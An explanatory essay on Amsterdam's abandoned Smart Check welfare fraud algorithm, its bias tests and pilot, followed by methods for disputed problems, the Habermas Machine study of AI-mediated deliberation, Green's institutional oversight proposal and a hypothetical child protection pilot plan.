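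In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, an algorithm to take over the caseworker's first look. It was meant to send fewer people to investigators, with a larger share of those sent turning out to have a problem. The city projected that it would keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

Officials knew what could go wrong because the national government had used an algorithm to draw up risk profiles and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child benefit fraud over six years. Most of the parents were migrants or migrants' children. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

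Smart Check therefore came with many safeguards. It used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. They chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. The city consulted data protection bodies and the consulting firm Deloitte, and gave journalists the code. According to the entry *Researchworthiness* in the national government's Algorithm Register, one employee would check each flag, another would investigate the application, and a third would make the decision. Staff also received training and instructions on automation bias.

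Amsterdam's welfare fraud model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application deserved investigation. The city admitted that this label was open to interpretation, according to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, for which the investigative journalism group Lighthouse Reports tested the model. More than half of the training cases were labelled as deserving investigation, although caseworkers flagged only around 7% of people in their ordinary work.

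### Which unfairness should count?

Lighthouse Reports compared how the original model treated Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

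The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse on the last. The city could not equalise all four measures at once, so it chose to equalise the second, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

That aim is reasonable, but the choice of measure also affected how serious the problem looked. On the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. Among applicants who had given the city nothing to investigate, the figure was 1.7 times. An applicant who had filled in the form correctly would probably care more about the second figure.

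To close the gap in wrongful flags between people with Western and non-Western nationalities, the developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to the Western group and less to the non-Western group, and they did the reverse among the other cases. This gap almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the developers had not tried to correct, grew.

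The city also tested its own caseworkers, which agencies rarely do before they introduce an algorithm. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch nationals. The original model had the opposite bias on nationality.

### The Participation Council's objections

In late 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others who advised the city on welfare. After two more meetings, the council recommended in March 2022 that the city stop.

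According to the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, members thought it discriminatory to treat characteristics such as age as signs of fraud. They considered it disproportionate to process so much personal data to find a few irregular applications, and put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3%. They also objected that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

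The city removed age and some other variables and carried on. The Participation Council could therefore influence what went into the model, but not whether the city would have a model at all. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that the council's members would ever have supported the idea, because they felt so strongly about the benefit system. The elected city council had even less say at this stage. Its members learned of the project only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot.

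### What the pilot found

The model scored nearly 1,600 applications in the spring and summer of 2023, and a flag could now lead to a real investigation. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased, while the chance that one would uncover a problem barely changed. The bias had also reversed. The model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. According to a more favourable account on Openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive.

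These accounts conflict on how well the model worked, but they may differ less on bias than they seem to. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would mean 98 women wrongly flagged and 80 men. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. The city would have needed about 6,400 applicants to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Lighthouse Reports also points out that the city could no longer compare the model with caseworkers, because the model did all the initial screening during the pilot.

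Lighthouse Reports suspects that the model flagged too many people because the cut-off was too low for everyday applications, which contain far fewer problems than the training data. The city could have raised the cut-off. The reversed bias is harder to explain.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not be sure that the tool did not discriminate. The city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The Algorithm Register now lists Smart Check as out of use, but the entry, last changed in September 2025, still includes more equal treatment among the tool's advantages.

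### Did the safeguards work, or should the city never have started?

Smart Check's safeguards arguably worked. Amsterdam looked for bias, tried to correct it, ran a limited pilot and stopped when the results were disappointing. De Koning wanted perhaps another 12 months to improve the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, noted that ending it meant going back to caseworkers whom the city's own tests had found to be biased. The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but as of June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

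Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought the city had applied every recommended safeguard to a fundamentally bad idea. He questioned whether a government may use data on past behaviour to judge what citizens will do, and asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, wondered whether the money could have paid for more staff to talk to residents in person.

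Other critics question this use of algorithms altogether. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts suggests that it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place. Amnesty International wants to ban governments from using risk profiling, according to van Trigt's (2026) article *Amnesty International*, which also notes how little evidence there is that such algorithms work.

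The two views are compatible because they concern different decisions. The tests gave the city good reason to stop, but they could not show whether it should have been looking for suspicious applicants at all. The Participation Council raised that question a year before the pilot but had no power to force a decision. Some applicants whom the model wrongly flagged were then investigated, so the experiment burdened the people who had objected to it.

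### Methods for disputed problems

Since the 1970s, researchers have developed problem structuring methods, which let people work on a problem before they agree on what it is.

In 1970, Rittel, who gave wicked problems their name, and Werner Kunz proposed one of the earliest methods for mapping a dispute, the issue-based information system. Participants write down a question, called an issue, then possible answers, called positions, and arguments for and against each. An argument can raise a new issue. In Amsterdam, the first issue might have been whether to score applicants. Someone in favour could argue that scoring would spare honest people an investigation, which raises the issue of whether someone who makes a mistake on a form counts as honest. The map keeps the rejected positions and the reasons for them, so people can reopen a question later without starting again.

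The evidence for this method comes mostly from accounts of its use. K. C. Burgess Yakemovic and Jeff Conklin tried it with a software team at the computer company NCR around 1990 and reported that writing up the arguments exposed design errors that the team had missed. They had no comparison team, so the team might have found the errors anyway.

Soft systems methodology, which Peter Checkland and colleagues developed at Lancaster University, starts from the idea that people see different purposes in the same organisation. Participants draw a "rich picture" of the situation, including its conflicts. They then write several short definitions of what the organisation could be for. Each definition names who benefits or suffers, who does the work, what the work changes, who could stop it, the limits it must accept, and the worldview that makes it seem worthwhile.

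For example, one group might define Amsterdam's welfare office as a system for protecting public money from incorrect claims, and another as a system for getting money to everyone entitled to it. Participants work out which activities each definition would require and compare them with what the office does now. The second definition requires someone to look for people who have not applied, so participants would check whether anyone does. They then look for feasible changes that all sides can live with. Checkland called this an accommodation, because people can accept a change without agreeing on why it is right.

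Werner Ulrich's critical systems heuristics focuses on power. It consists of 12 questions about whose interests a plan serves, who controls it, whose knowledge counts and who speaks for those it affects. Participants answer each question twice, first for how things are and then for how they should be. In Amsterdam, officials controlled the plan and benefit recipients only advised on it. The city would have had to defend that arrangement when answering how things should be.

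It is hard to say how well these methods work, because much of the evidence comes from case reports by the people who ran the sessions or from participants' own opinions. In 2002 Étienne Rouwette and colleagues reviewed 107 cases of a related method, group model building, in which people jointly build a diagram or simulation of a problem. Most of the reported effects on learning and commitment were positive, but few studies had a control group. Critics such as Michael Jackson have argued that soft systems methodology depends on open discussion, which powerful participants can prevent. For example, a welfare recipient may not speak freely in front of the official who decides on their benefits.

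### Can AI help people find common ground?

Good facilitators are scarce, and a discussion format that works with ten people won't work with ten thousand. Language models might help with both problems. The best-known test of this is the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

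In groups of about five, people privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements. Another predicted how each member would rank them, and the system used a simulated election to choose which to show. Members privately ranked those statements and criticised the winner. The system then wrote revised versions, and the group voted again. Each question took about 15 minutes.

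The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and had one member of each write the group's statement, with some training and the promise of a bonus. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. They also endorsed it more strongly, even after the researchers allowed for its greater length. Outside judges rated the machine's statements as clearer and more informative, but their ratings did not differ significantly for summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

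Criticism improved the statements. In three sets of groups, people preferred the revised version to the original 64% to 68% of the time. In a further test, they ranked revisions higher when the machine had received their criticisms. Members' views moved closer together after they used the machine, but not after they exchanged opinions without a mediator. The main results held in an online citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the UK population.

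The human mediators were fellow participants rather than professionals, so the result doesn't show that the machine is better than an expert mediator. The groups also had nothing to decide, whereas a parent who might lose a child, or a screener who might be blamed for a death, has much more reason to refuse to agree. And a statement that everyone endorses may leave out whatever they disagreed about.

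Somebody also has to set the machine's own goal. Suppose five people score two statements out of ten. Four give statement A a 9 and the fifth gives it a 1, while all five give statement B a 6. A rule that maximises the average score selects A, and a rule that protects the least satisfied person selects B. The researchers used a ranked election, but *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains that designers could change the rule to give minorities more weight. The paper also reports that the machine at first weighted majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but gave minority views too much weight after the criticisms.

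Critics doubt that common ground is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason with one another. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that participants cannot talk to each other directly. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI ran it, particularly if they were sceptical of AI. An agency that relied on AI-run deliberation might therefore not hear from the people most likely to object to its other algorithms.

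Later work tries to involve more people. *Habermolt* (2026) argues that participants' attention is now the limit, because they still have to read, write and come back. It proposes letting AI representatives deliberate for them. That would save time, but participants would miss the chance to change their minds during the discussion. The paper also describes Pol.is, an online tool that groups people by how they vote on each other's statements. Pol.is shows where opinion divides instead of producing a single text. This may be more useful to an agency that needs to know what its critics would never accept.

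### Green's proposal

None of these methods gives anyone authority, so a city can hold excellent discussions and then do what it had already planned. Green's survey of oversight policies led him to propose "institutional oversight", a set of rules for deciding whether to adopt a tool.

Under his proposal, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that any human oversight it relies on will work. The public and its representatives would then review that justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without their approval. The agency would bear the burden of proof, whereas at present critics usually have to prove harm after an algorithm is in use.

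Under such rules, Amsterdam's officials would have had to make their case to the elected council before the pilot, rather than just inform it. They would also have needed better evidence that their human checks worked. The register entry describes the three employees and their training, but gives no figures on how often staff rejected a wrong flag.

A small agency may be unable to afford such a review. The rules could match the effort to the stakes, with a short form for software that sorts mail and a full review for software that helps decide whom to investigate.

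Delay is a more serious objection when a tool would do good. Tessler and colleagues describe how patients, doctors and advocates in the United States argued over the rules for allocating donated kidneys. The resulting rules were widely praised but, by their account, took 20 years. In Colorado, children whose teams could see a risk score seemed to have fewer hospital admissions for injuries, so a long review there might have left some children less protected. Setting a deadline for the review would help, and so would allowing a small trial while it continues.

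Organised groups may also dominate a public review, because they have the time and staff to attend. A tool's supplier can send experts, while a parent under investigation may be working or afraid to speak. Paying people to take part and choosing some of them by lottery would reduce the imbalance. Majority approval also has limits, because welfare recipients are a small part of a city's population and most voters might accept a burden they will never bear. Discrimination law therefore has to apply regardless of the vote.

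The hardest objection to Green's rules is that they cover new tools but not existing human decisions, which can be just as unfair. Gore-Langton (2026) reports in *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* that the fraud unit of the Dutch benefits agency UWV fines people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. The finding comes from an internal analysis that the agency's board had held since the previous December. If an agency has to prove fairness only for new algorithms, it can avoid scrutiny by changing nothing. A review should therefore compare the tool with current practice, and the agency should have to correct any unfairness the comparison reveals, even if the tool is rejected.

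### A child protection agency's choices, step by step

A hypothetical county is considering its first risk score for its child protection hotline, and it follows the order that Amsterdam's experience suggests.

To frame the problem, the county asks screeners, parents, teachers, doctors and young people who have been in care what is going wrong. Parents meet separately from the officials who could investigate them. The answers suggest different tools.

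| What people think is wrong | What a model could predict | What a high score would lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Staff overlook children in danger | A hospital admission for an injury | A faster visit |
| The agency investigates too many families | An investigation that finds nothing | A second look before anyone visits |
| Families lack money or housing | An eviction | An offer of voluntary help |

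The county may also conclude that it needs no model. If screeners miss danger because each has too many calls, hiring more screeners could do more good than a model would. Whatever the county decides, it keeps a map of the arguments, including those it rejected.

Suppose the county decides that overlooked danger is the most urgent problem. It chooses hospital admissions for injuries as the target. This proxy depends less on the agency's own decisions than court-ordered removal does. But admissions will reveal little about neglect, so the county records that a low score does not indicate whether a child is fed. It also decides which gap between groups matters most. Parents may care most about needless investigations and doctors about missed injuries, so the county agrees to report both and states which will count for more if they conflict.

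The elected county board should approve the purpose, the target and the range within which the cut-off may move. The agency's director should set the cut-off within that range, and screeners should be able to override any score. A paid panel of parents and former foster children should be able to require the board to hold a public vote on whether to continue. This would give the panel more power than Amsterdam's Participation Council had, without letting a few people decide for everyone.

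The county pilots the tool by showing screeners the score for a random half of calls and comparing the two halves. Beforehand, it publishes the results that would end the pilot, such as more investigations with no fall in injuries. It also works out what the pilot is too small to detect. If one group makes up a tenth of the calls, and the county wants an 80% chance of detecting that needless investigations affect 12.2% of that group and 10% of everyone else, it would need about 19,000 scored calls. With 15,000 calls a year, half of them scored, that would take two and a half years. If the county can't wait that long, it should tell the board that the pilot may miss such a gap, and have reviewers read a sample of that group's files in the meantime.

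People who did not build or buy the tool review the results and report to the board on a fixed date. Their report covers both halves of the pilot, so the board also learns how fair the screeners are without the score. The panel publishes its own assessment, and nobody averages it with the agency's.

**Revise or withdraw.** If the score fails because of missing records, the developers can repair and retest it. If injuries fall but parents have stopped asking the agency for help because they fear the score, better data won't solve the problem, and the county has to go back to the first step. A new target requires a new pilot, since evidence about the old target no longer applies. The board's approval expires after three years unless the board votes to renew it, so the tool can't continue by default.

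Withdrawing the tool takes preparation. Screeners need regular practice without the score while it is still in use. The county has to trace families whom it investigated because of faulty scores and correct their records. After it withdraws the tool, it also has to keep measuring how screeners treat different groups and publish the results on a date that the agency can't move.
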